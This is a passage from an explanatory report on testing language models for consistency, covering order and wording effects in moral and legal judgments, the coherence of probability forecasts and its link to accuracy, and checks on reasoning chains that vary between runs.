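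| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Models and people all gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating passage came last. The order affected GPT-5.2 much less than GPT-4o. The researchers tried telling the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their ratings. For GPT-4o, only the instruction to reason carefully clearly weakened the effect, reducing it by about a third of a point but not eliminating it.

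Each average covers at least 166 ratings, so random variation between runs mostly cancels out. This makes the finding more reliable than the one about reordered premises, which lacked a repeat-run baseline. But a shift in the average doesn't show which individual ratings were wrong.

GPT-4o also violated the relation that asking for an earlier rating should not change the final one, which few people would think to test. Having to give an earlier rating raised the final one by 0.70 points when the incriminating passage came first and by 1.27 when it came last. A court or company that uses a model for step-by-step reviews could therefore change the outcome by adding a step.

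### Moral questions asked in two ways

404 Media gives an example of a moral test with a fairly secure relation between the answers. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The first question is whether you leave the call to help, and the second is whether you stay on the call rather than help. Someone who answers "no" to both has rejected both options.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put such questions to people and to four language models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. They found that the models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, repeated this result and found that most models also tended to answer "no", which people did not. The models' advice could therefore reverse when only the wording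 of the question changed. A third study, with 491 people, found both patterns again in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit posts. The researchers also compared models with and without fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular use, and tentatively attributed the biases to that training.

A model that says "no" twice might be avoiding the word, choosing the option printed second, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities using 20 dilemmas, ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and 1.35 million trials. Take one course of action in a dilemma. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours it when "yes" is the answer in its favour, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

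z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 measures the model's stance, and

b = p₊ − p₋ measures the pull of the word "yes".

If a model favours a course of action 20% of the time when that means answering "yes" and 90% of the time when it means answering "no", then b is −0.7 and z is only 0.1. Most of the apparent moral opinion in either version is a preference for answering "no".

Huang then varied which word came first on the page. Averaging b over the two layouts leaves the effect of the word, and half the difference between them gives the effect of position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning turned off, had a b of −0.91 when "yes" came first. The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21, so with "no" printed first the figure would be −0.49. (These numbers rest on fewer readable replies than Huang had planned.)

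This test can miss biases that a more careful one detects. GPT-5.6 Luna, with no reasoning requested, had a b of just −0.08. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varied what they stood for, Luna showed a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever course that verdict supported. In the yes/no version, a bias against the word "yes" had presumably offset this preference. Each of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one such effect, and more reasoning often weakened the effects without removing them all.

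Preferring an option because it is listed second can't be defended as a moral view, and neither can preferring it because of its label. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered the models' moral judgments. They argue that earlier conclusions about those judgments no longer hold.

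Approving and opposing are slightly less clear opposites, because someone with no opinion may honestly say that they do neither. Huang acknowledges treating the two as complements. Many of the contradictions also occurred in dilemmas where the model was close to indifferent. When it had a firm view, it usually gave the same verdict on both versions of the question, so almost any model would look consistent on a set of easy dilemmas.

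Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had other models classify the decisions. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored, and the decisions largely matched numerical ratings that the models had separately given each course of action (median correlation 0.87). So the models usually had a stable leaning, which being forced to answer "yes" or "no" had distorted.

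### Acting and letting things happen

The relation is much more doubtful when the two versions differ in what will happen if nobody intervenes. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. A friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether you would have them do it. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you would stop them.

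If you answer "no", the deer goes on suffering in the first version but dies quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias, because the outcomes are opposite. They count "yes" to both as action bias, and treat one "yes" and one "no" as a consistent preference about the deer.

The eight models tested answered "no" twice in 6.3% to 55% of 218 such pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but answered "yes" twice in another 22.7%, so it was consistent by this standard in 71% of pairs. Llama 3.1 70B answered "no" twice in 11% but was consistent in 84.4%. Ranking the two models by omission bias alone would therefore put Gemini first, even though Llama was more consistent.

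These rates come from selected pairs and don't describe ordinary moral questions. Lee and colleagues started with 657 usable pairs and kept those on which a language model, playing five kinds of moral philosopher, reached opposing conclusions. The eight models showed omission bias in about 30% of the selected pairs and 12% of the rejected ones.

A thoughtful person could answer "no" to both questions about the deer without being confused. They might believe that ordering a death makes them responsible for it in a way that failing to prevent one does not. Or they might treat the friend's judgment as evidence, since the friend knows about such things and has already judged in the second version that the deer should die. By calling the pattern a bias, Lee and colleagues assume that only the outcome should decide the answer, though they say that their measure doesn't imply that acting or refraining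 is morally better.

Lee and colleagues' attempts to reduce the double "no" give some indication of whether the models were following a principle of non-interference. When asked to state the relevant moral principle before answering, a model answered "no" both times less often on average and was more often consistent about the outcome. If the models had a settled belief in non-interference, stating it first should have preserved the double "no". The evidence is weak, because the instruction may have changed which principle the models used. Some answers also changed to "yes" both times, which is no more consistent. Asking the models to imagine the reversed situation made the double "no" more common.

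### When the wording is evidence

Even two descriptions of the same facts can justify different answers. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, discuss a treatment with a 10% mortality rate and another with a 90% survival rate. Most people prefer the second, although the rates are equivalent. They point out that a doctor may choose the description with the available alternatives in mind, and so give the patient something to rely on.

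Suppose, to take invented figures, that doctors describe a treatment by its survival rate 80% of the time if it is better than the alternatives and 40% of the time if it isn't. A patient who thought both equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that the treatment is better at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%.

If the doctor had mentioned mortality instead, the figure would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. The patient who reacts to the wording has reasoned correctly, and a tester who required the same answer to both descriptions would report an error where there is none.

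This defence works only if the person who chose the wording had relevant information. It doesn't excuse a model that changes its moral verdict because of a letter in brackets. A tester can also rule it out by giving both rates in each version or by saying that a coin toss decided the description. If the answer still changes, the tester has better grounds for calling the change a mistake.

Researchers have begun to separate these cases. *Framing Matters* (2026) argues that much work on language models confuses a change of framing with persuasion or with a change in the facts, and it tries to vary only the framing. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) restricts its edits to negation, because "not" has an exact effect on a sentence's meaning. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes independently assessing whether two paraphrases contain the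 same morally relevant facts. That assessment is itself a moral judgment, so reviewers who share the testers' assumptions may approve a bad relation.

A better reasoner may therefore fail a test because its testers are wrong. If a court believed that a nobleman's word should count for more than a servant's, its officials might build a test in which the verdict has to become more favourable when the witness is a nobleman. A fair-minded judge would fail it repeatedly. This can't happen with a rotated chessboard, because a stronger player has no reason to reject the symmetry. In ethics, a new insight and an ordinary contradiction can look the same to a tester who records only the answers. To distinguish them, the tester has to ask the system how the two cases differ, then check whether it treats that difference the same way elsewhere.

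### Coherent views can be bad ones

A system that passes every test requiring the same verdict on two equivalent cases would also pass with all its verdicts reversed. The reversed system would condemn whatever the original approves and approve whatever it condemns, but it would still give equivalent cases the same verdict. The reversal wouldn't affect the yes/no tests either, because two answers that differed before would still differ. On any question that has a right answer, at least one of the two systems is consistently wrong, and these tests can't be used to tell which.

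The bail test can tell such a pair apart. If the original system ever grants bail on a light record and denies it on a heavier one, its opposite does the reverse and fails. The test works because its relation specifies which way the answer should move, which is already a moral claim. To rule out bad views, a tester has to build more moral claims into the relations, which gives other people more to dispute.

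Removing a contradiction doesn't necessarily improve a system. A system that denies bail to a defendant with a lighter record and grants it to one with a heavier record can become consistent by granting bail to both or denying it to both. Dentella and colleagues make a related argument against removing all cognitive biases from language models, because every correction requires someone to choose what the model should do instead. They don't object to measuring the biases.

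People who defend coherence as a standard can accept most of this. PsyPost, reporting on the experiments by Cheung and colleagues, calls consistency essential to sound moral reasoning, which is a weaker claim than calling it sufficient. Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a future system absolutely just because it passes simple checks, and Huang says coherence doesn't establish moral competence.

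They argue for testing moral consistency anyway because an incoherent answer gives people nothing definite to evaluate. If a model approves or opposes the same act depending on how someone asks, critics can't tell from a single reply which view to argue against, whereas they could identify and challenge a bad view that the model held consistently. Two users in the same situation may also get opposite advice just because they phrased the question differently, which is unfair whatever the right advice was. And anyone who knows about the weakness can choose the wording that produces the answer they want.

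## Can incoherent probabilities expose a poor forecaster before the events happen?

In 2023, GPT-4 often gave forecasts that broke Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability. Fluri and colleagues put together 51 pairs of future events and asked for four numbers about each pair: the probability of A, the probability of B, the probability of A if B happens, and the probability of B if A happens. Under Bayes' rule,

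P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A),

where the bar means "given that". Each side is a way of working out the chance that A and B both happen, so the two sides must be equal. With GPT-4's numbers they differed by more than 0.04 in 58.8% of the pairs. One route might imply a 10% chance of both events, for example, and the other a 15% chance.

Statisticians call a set of probabilities incoherent if it breaks any law of probability. GPT-4's forecasts were incoherent, but nobody could tell at the time how accurate they were, because the outcomes would only become known between 2024 and 2050.

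Forecasting suits metamorphic tests because researchers can measure forecasters' coherence today and, once the events have happened, check whether the more coherent forecasters were more accurate. If coherence reliably predicts accuracy, researchers can use it to compare forecasters on questions that will stay open for decades.

GPT-4 did much better on simpler rules. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but they missed by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases, compared with 52.6% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 58.8% for Bayes' rule used a stricter cut-off, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10.9%. Fluri and colleagues also asked identical questions four times to measure random variation, which accounted for less than a fifth of the large differences they had found between paraphrases.

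### Ten checks on a forecaster

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this work to ten checks and compared the results with accuracy. Suppose that A is a recession next year and B is the government losing the next election, and write F(A) for the probability that a forecaster gives to A. The negation check requires

F(A) + F(not A) = 1,

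so a forecaster who puts the chance of a recession at 20% must put the chance of no recession at 80%.

The consequence check is the rule from the World Cup example. If A implies C, then

F(A) ≤ F(C).

The conditional check requires

F(A) × F(B | A) = F(A and B).

If the forecaster thinks a recession has a 20% chance of happening and the government has a 70% chance of losing if it does, the chance of a recession and a defeat together must be 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%.

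The expected-evidence check also uses the chance of defeat without a recession:

F(B) = F(B | A) × F(A) + F(B | not A) × (1 − F(A)).

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening, and puts the chance of defeat at 70% if it happens and 40% if it doesn't. The overall chance of defeat must then be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 46%. A forecaster that answers 60% has contradicted itself, even if each of its four answers sounds reasonable.

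The paraphrase check requires equal probabilities for two wordings of the same question. The "and", "or" and "and-or" checks limit how the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" can relate to those of A and B. The "but" check requires the probability of "A or B" to equal the probability of A plus the probability of "B but not A". The last check extends the conditional rule to three events.

GPT-4o wrote most of the related questions, and a second model call rejected sets that lacked the intended structure. The forecaster answered each question separately, without seeing the others. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that combining the detailed conditions of two questions is difficult, so some reported violations may not be real.

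### The profit a bettor could guarantee

A forecaster that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next has contradicted itself, but hardly enough to matter. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure the size of a contradiction by treating the forecasts as prices in a betting market.

Suppose a forecaster gives A a 50% chance and "not A" a 60% chance. A bettor could sell the forecaster a ticket on each, for $0.50 and $0.60, with each ticket paying $1 if its event happens. The bettor would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happens. But if the prices never changed, the bettor could repeat this forever, so even a tiny contradiction would be worth an unlimited amount.

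The researchers avoid this with a market maker that changes its prices as people trade. A bettor who moves an event's price from a to b makes log b − log a if the event happens and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. One of these amounts is negative, so a single bet can always lose money. But a bettor who bets on several related events at once may be able to profit in every possible outcome. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

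For an event and its opposite, the bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, choosing p so that the profit is the same either way. The guaranteed profit is then

V = −2 log( √(F(A) × (1 − F(not A))) + √((1 − F(A)) × F(not A)) ).

With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6,

V = −2 log(√0.20 + √0.30) ≈ 0.010.

The bettor moves the price of A to about 0.45 and that of its opposite to 0.55, and makes about one cent. With forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01,

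V = −2 log(√0.8811 + √0.0011) ≈ 0.057.

Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, but the second contradiction is more than five times as large by this measure. In the second pair, the forecast of 0.89 for A implies an 11% chance that A fails, while the forecast of 0.01 for "not A" implies a 1% chance. The first pair implies chances of 50% and 40% for A, which is a much smaller disagreement in relative terms.

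Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, so the first pair only just fails. Their second measure, which they call frequentist, compares each contradiction with the random error expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by running many simulations of the world.

### Were the incoherent forecasters less accurate?

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For a single forecast p, it is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

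Paleka and colleagues tested language models that were current in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-preview. They created fifteen forecasters by varying the model and whether it reasoned step by step. The researchers used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

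Contradictions were common. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed 58% of the negation checks on the market questions.

The table shows how closely the arbitrage measure tracked the Brier score across forecasters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. The last column shows which checks a forecaster would pass by answering 50% to every question.

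| Check | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | Does always answering 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Conditional, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
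| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

With the frequentist measure, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. So the less coherent forecasters were generally less accurate, but the strength of the relationship depended heavily on the check. On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on the negation check were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

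The 0.92 is the highest of forty correlations, one for each combination of ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures, so some luck probably contributed to it. The correlation also depends a good deal on the measure. For expected evidence on the market questions, it is 0.20 with the arbitrage measure and 0.77 with the frequentist one, although both use the same forecasts.

The correlation was also measured on at most fourteen forecasters. Paleka and colleagues had excluded any that did worse than a constant 50%, because including them would have made the relationship look stronger. For fourteen independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.81, which includes zero. These forecasters weren't independent, because several used the same model and different models can share errors.

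General ability could also explain much of the correlation, because a more capable model may be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlations were 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, only a little below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the arbitrage measure that combines all ten checks. The conditional checks correlated considerably more strongly with the Brier scores than MMLU did, which suggests that they measure something more specific than general ability, though MMLU is only a rough guide to general ability.

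Even if ability explains the whole relationship, coherence could still help in choosing between two forecasters. It would be much less useful for deciding whether to believe a particular forecast, because the correlations are calculated from each system's average scores.

### Why always answering 50% passes most of the checks

A forecaster can pass seven of the ten checks without any knowledge of the world by answering 50% to every question. It gives an event and its opposite 0.5 each, which adds up to 1, and it gives two paraphrases the same answer. It also passes the expected-evidence check, which requires its answer to equal 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. It fails the conditional check because it gives the chance of both events as 0.5, when it should be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

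On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails also have the highest correlations. This may be because a poor forecaster can do well on the other seven by staying close to 50%. The pattern is weaker on the market questions, where the "but" check has a correlation of only 0.20.

More checks can't solve the problem completely. A forecaster could imagine one detailed future and give a probability of 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else. Its forecasts would obey all ten rules and every other law of probability, however far-fetched that future was.

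### Making a forecaster coherent

If incoherent forecasters tend to be inaccurate, removing the contradictions might make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that takes a question, generates a related one and asks a language model for the probability of each. It then adjusts both probabilities to the prices that the bettor in the arbitrage measure would choose, and returns the adjusted probability for the original question. If the model gave an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the program would return about 0.45 for the event.

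The program can still contradict itself. When asked about the opposite event, it generates a new partner for that question and may adjust its answer differently. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure up to four times, using GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. They tried only a few checks, partly because enforcing all ten with four repetitions would have cost about $2,500 per question.

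The table gives the results on the news questions after four rounds. Lower is better in every column.

| Check enforced | Negation violation | Conditional violation | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
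| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Enforcing the negation check reduced the negation violation by almost 90%, but it doubled the conditional violation and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing one check doesn't reliably improve accuracy or performance on the other checks.

Expected evidence was a partial exception. Enforcing it reduced the average violation on all ten checks and slightly improved accuracy. But this version also asked the model about a new related event in each round, so the improvement may have come from the extra information or from averaging more answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing this version with a forecaster that thinks about the same related questions before answering, which would help separate these explanations.

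Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and performance on Bayes' rule did not improve.

### When "true" and "false" add up to more than one

In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (October 2026), Imel and Qi show what averaging away a contradiction can and can't achieve. They tested three small open models with three to four billion parameters each. They simulated groups rather than studying forecasts. In each group, copies of a model judged the probability that a claim was true after seeing their own previous answer and their neighbours' answers.

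The researchers replaced each claim with its opposite and every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p. The information was otherwise unchanged, so the answers to the two versions should have added up to 1. For one model, Qwen3-4B, they added up to an average of 1.18 in 2,304 simulated situations and 1.19 for 48 real claims that fact-checkers had already judged.

All three models also failed when both outcomes were described positively, as in "the token is red" and "the token is blue", so difficulty with the word "not" can't fully explain their contradictions. The contradictions were two to ten times as large as the differences between paraphrases, and they persisted after the researchers averaged 80 answers to each question.

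An average total close to 1 can hide large contradictions, because totals that are too high offset totals that are too low. For claims that the fact-checkers had refuted, Qwen's totals averaged 1.02, but a typical pair's total differed from 1 by 0.29.

Imel and Qi repaired each pair of answers by averaging the first answer with the probability that the second implied. If the two answers add up to 1 + δ, this averaging reduces the mean Brier score across the two wordings by exactly δ²/4, whether the claim is true or false.

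Suppose a model gives a claim 0.70 and its opposite 0.48. The second answer implies 0.52 for the claim, so averaging the two gives a repaired answer of 0.61. If the claim is true, the original answers have squared errors of 0.090 and 0.230, which average 0.160, and the repaired answer has a squared error of 0.152. The repaired answer is slightly better than that average but worse than the first answer, and the person doing the averaging can't know this in advance.

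The guarantee also applies only to one pair of answers, but in the simulations each answer affected later questions. By the final round, the repair had beaten the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

A repair that uses more information has worked better for a recent forecasting system. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 with a news search. They used another model to generate related questions, then trained a small language model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind all of them. On questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, the Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

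Coherence alone doesn't explain that improvement. When Yuan and colleagues moved the forecasts to the nearest coherent set, they removed every measured contradiction, but the Brier score fell by only 2.8%. An untrained language model also removed all the contradictions, but its forecasts were 4% less accurate than the originals. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning seems to help the model work out which of the contradictory forecasts to change.

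### Do newer models show the same link?

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) is the closest replication of the correlation. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on stock returns from late 2025.

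They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked separately about each range and each combination of two or three ranges, 14 events in all. In one example, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, rather than their sum of 78.33%. A bettor could have exploited that contradiction for a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

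Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee across all 14 forecasts. Their values aren't comparable with Paleka and colleagues' because this bettor trades at fixed prices with a limited stake. The average profit ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by coherence produced almost the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

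This is stronger evidence than the 2024 correlations, because a single measure covered every rule that applied to the 14 events. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and just 32 of the 105 differences between pairs of models were statistically clear. Both scores also came from the same forecasts. A contradiction necessarily adds to the Brier score, as Imel and Qi's formula shows for pairs, so part of the correlation follows from how the score is calculated.

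Some of the models' training data may also have included the stock returns. A model that had memorized the returns would be accurate and coherent without forecasting anything. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the test period, so its training data couldn't have included them.

The model's answers were identical in all five runs 95% of the time, so its contradictions weren't mainly due to chance. But they depended on irrelevant details in the prompt. Telling the model that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning made its forecasts less coherent, and some other irrelevant remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

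When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. Testing how a forecaster treats questions from different users therefore requires asking each question in a separate conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which applies similar tests to ForecastBench questions, treats coherence within a single conversation as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate ones.

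Unlike some other studies, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did not find widespread incoherence. It reports that most models correctly handled sets of mutually exclusive events and events that imply one another. The test of implied events corresponds to the consequence check, which was also one of the easier checks for o1-mini in 2024. A model can pass such checks and still fail the conditional ones, which were more closely related to accuracy.

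Training experiments provide some further evidence about why coherence and accuracy go together. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that rewarded a model for forecasting outcomes correctly. The training improved the model's forecasts and, without aiming at coherence, also reduced its arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark. ArbitrageForecaster's extra coherence, however, didn't reliably improve its forecasts.

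### Questions that resolve in 2028

All these comparisons with accuracy use questions that resolved within days or months. To test whether the link holds over several years, Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions in 2024 that resolve by the end of 2028, and turned them into 3,000 sets of related questions. The 900 include whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row, and whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union.

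The one forecaster tested on this benchmark, a version of GPT-4o that reasoned step by step, failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks, but only 7% of the consequence checks. Researchers will be able to calculate its Brier score when the questions resolve, but to learn whether coherence predicts accuracy, they need forecasts from many systems, made before the answers are known.

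Coherence tests can also be applied to forecasts of much more distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years later. The guaranteed profits were between 0.007 and 0.008 per dollar staked, compared with 0.002 for next-day forecasts from GPT-OSS-120B. These forecasts are already known to contradict each other, but nobody can check whether coherence predicts accuracy that far ahead until the late 2020s at the earliest.

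## How are long chains of reasoning tested when every run differs?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A longer chain gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The model also picks many of its words at random, so two runs on the same problem can produce different steps and answers. If the answer changes after a tester rewrites the problem, it may have changed by chance rather than because of the rewrite.

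Suppose each step has a 0.5% chance of containing an error. The chance that all 100 steps of a chain are right is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61,

and for 1,000 steps it is below 1%.

This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that any error ruins the answer, but neither assumption is quite true. *InT* (2026), a paper on having models correct their own chains, points out that later errors are often consequences of earlier ones. If each new mistake led to four more on average, only 0.1% of steps would contain a new mistake, and about 90% of 100-step chains would contain none. Models also notice some of their mistakes. A model that made independent errors in 0.5% of steps but repaired four out of five would reach the right answer about 90% of the time.

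### How much is agreement between two runs worth?

Without an answer key, a tester can run the model twice and see whether the answers match. Let p be the chance that a run is right, and c the chance that two wrong runs give the same wrong answer. If the runs are independent, the chance that a shared answer is right is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)² × c).

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so c is 1. If the answer is a long number or a formula, two wrong runs will rarely give the same answer. The table uses the 61% figure from above.

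| Chance that two wrong runs coincide | How often the runs agree | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (yes/no question) | 52% | 70% |
| 25% | 41% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% | 99.6% |

A tester can therefore learn more by asking for the quantity a verdict is based on, such as how large an effect is rather than whether there is one.

The 70% figure assumes that any error makes the answer wrong, but a faulty argument about a yes/no question can still reach the right answer by luck. If half of the faulty chains did so, each run would be right about 80% of the time and a shared answer about 94% of the time. The assumption that runs are independent matters even more, because a model may make the same mistake at a confusing step every time.

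### Where to put the check

Testers can do more than compare final answers, as a problem from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. The task is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit stands for a value from 0 to 15 and takes up to four bits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. It is easy to overlook this and get 5 × 4 = 20. Suppose a model answers 20 and the tester doesn't know the correct answer.

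To check the final answer, the tester can also ask how many bits twice the number has. Doubling puts a zero on the end of a binary number, so the answer must go up by exactly one. In base 16, twice 66666 is CCCCC, where C stands for 12. The tempting argument counts four bits for each base-16 digit, so it gives 20 for both numbers and fails the test. If the tester multiplies by 16 instead, the answer must go up by four. The argument then gives 20 and 24, so the test misses the mistake.

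A longer solution converts the number to decimal first, and its **intermediate claim** that the number equals 419,430 can be checked separately. A number and the sum of its base-16 digits leave the same remainder when divided by 15. Here the digits add up to 30, so the decimal value must be divisible by 15, and 419,430 is. This check would catch a slip to 419,420 but would miss one to 419,340, which is also divisible by 15.

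The decimal value also provides a second derivation. It lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the number has 19 bits, which conflicts with the 20 obtained by counting four bits for every digit. The comparison is useful because the second derivation doesn't use that shortcut. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied made a similar comparison within a single chain. It started towards 20, got 19 from the decimal value, rechecked its arithmetic, and then worked out that leading zeros don't count.

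The tester can also derive **consequences** from the argument. If every base-16 digit needed four bits, the number 1 would have four bits, but it has one, so this special case refutes the rule. A limiting case is less effective here. A row of n sixes has 4n − 1 bits and the faulty rule gives 4n, but both give four bits per digit in the limit.

Finally, the tester can **restart from the middle**, keeping the first part of the chain and having the model write the rest several times. If some continuations end in 19 and others in 20, the kept part doesn't determine the answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar method for repair, which keeps the steps that have passed a check and regenerates the rest. But every continuation starts with any mistakes in the kept part, so if the tester cuts the chain just after a wrong decimal value, the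 continuations may all reach the same wrong answer.

Asking the model how confident it is would be less informative, though easier. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that expressed confidence was 4.55 out of 5 in wrong chains and 4.87 in correct ones.

### Separating a violation from chance

To separate the effect of a rewrite from ordinary variation between runs, the tester needs to run each original problem at least twice as a baseline.

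Suppose a tester has 200 problems. The tester runs the original version of each problem twice and a rewritten version once, then compares the first original run with each of the other two runs. The counts below are invented.

| | Rewritten version: same answer | Rewritten version: different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeat run: same answer** | 164 | 20 |
| **Repeat run: different answer** | 6 | 10 |

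The answer changed on 30 problems (15%) after the rewrite and on 16 (8%) after a simple repeat, so about half of the apparent violation rate is ordinary variation between runs.

A paired test can show whether the remaining difference might be luck. It uses only the 26 problems on which exactly one of the two comparisons produced a change. If rewriting had no effect, the repeat run and the rewritten run would be interchangeable, so each of the 26 would be equally likely to fall on either side. The split is 20 to 6. A fair coin tossed 26 times gives a split at least that uneven about 0.9% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. With 40 problems and a split of 4 to 1, the figure would be 37.5%, and the tester could conclude very little.

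This test applies to the set of problems as a whole. To tell whether rewriting changed the answer to one particular problem, a tester needs many runs of both versions. Suppose the model answers "no" in 2 of 20 runs of the original and 9 of 20 runs of the rewritten version. A permutation test shuffles the 40 answers, splits them into two groups of 20, and repeats this many times. The groups differ by seven or more "no" answers in about 3% of the shuffles, so the wording probably matters. But a tester who checks 100 problems this way should expect a few such results even if wording never matters.

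Testers still need a baseline when they turn off the random choice of words. The output can still vary a little, as Zheng and colleagues noted. Even if it didn't, a model almost evenly split between answers would give the same one every time, and a trivial change of wording could switch it to another. The contradiction would be real, but it would show that the model was nearly undecided on the question, and perhaps little about the rewrite.

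### Agents and rephrased science problems

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested how rewording 19 science, mathematics and economics problems affected seven models' reasoning. Each problem had eight versions: the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts reordered, a longer one, a shorter one, one set as an academic exercise, one set in a business, and a "contrastive" one that added a comparison with another scenario or a common misconception. The models had to reason step by step and answered each version once, with random word choice turned on.

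The researchers scored each response on how similar it was in meaning to a reference solution, rather than marking it right or wrong. They used a small language model to measure the similarity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They called a response stable if its score was within 0.05 of the original response's.

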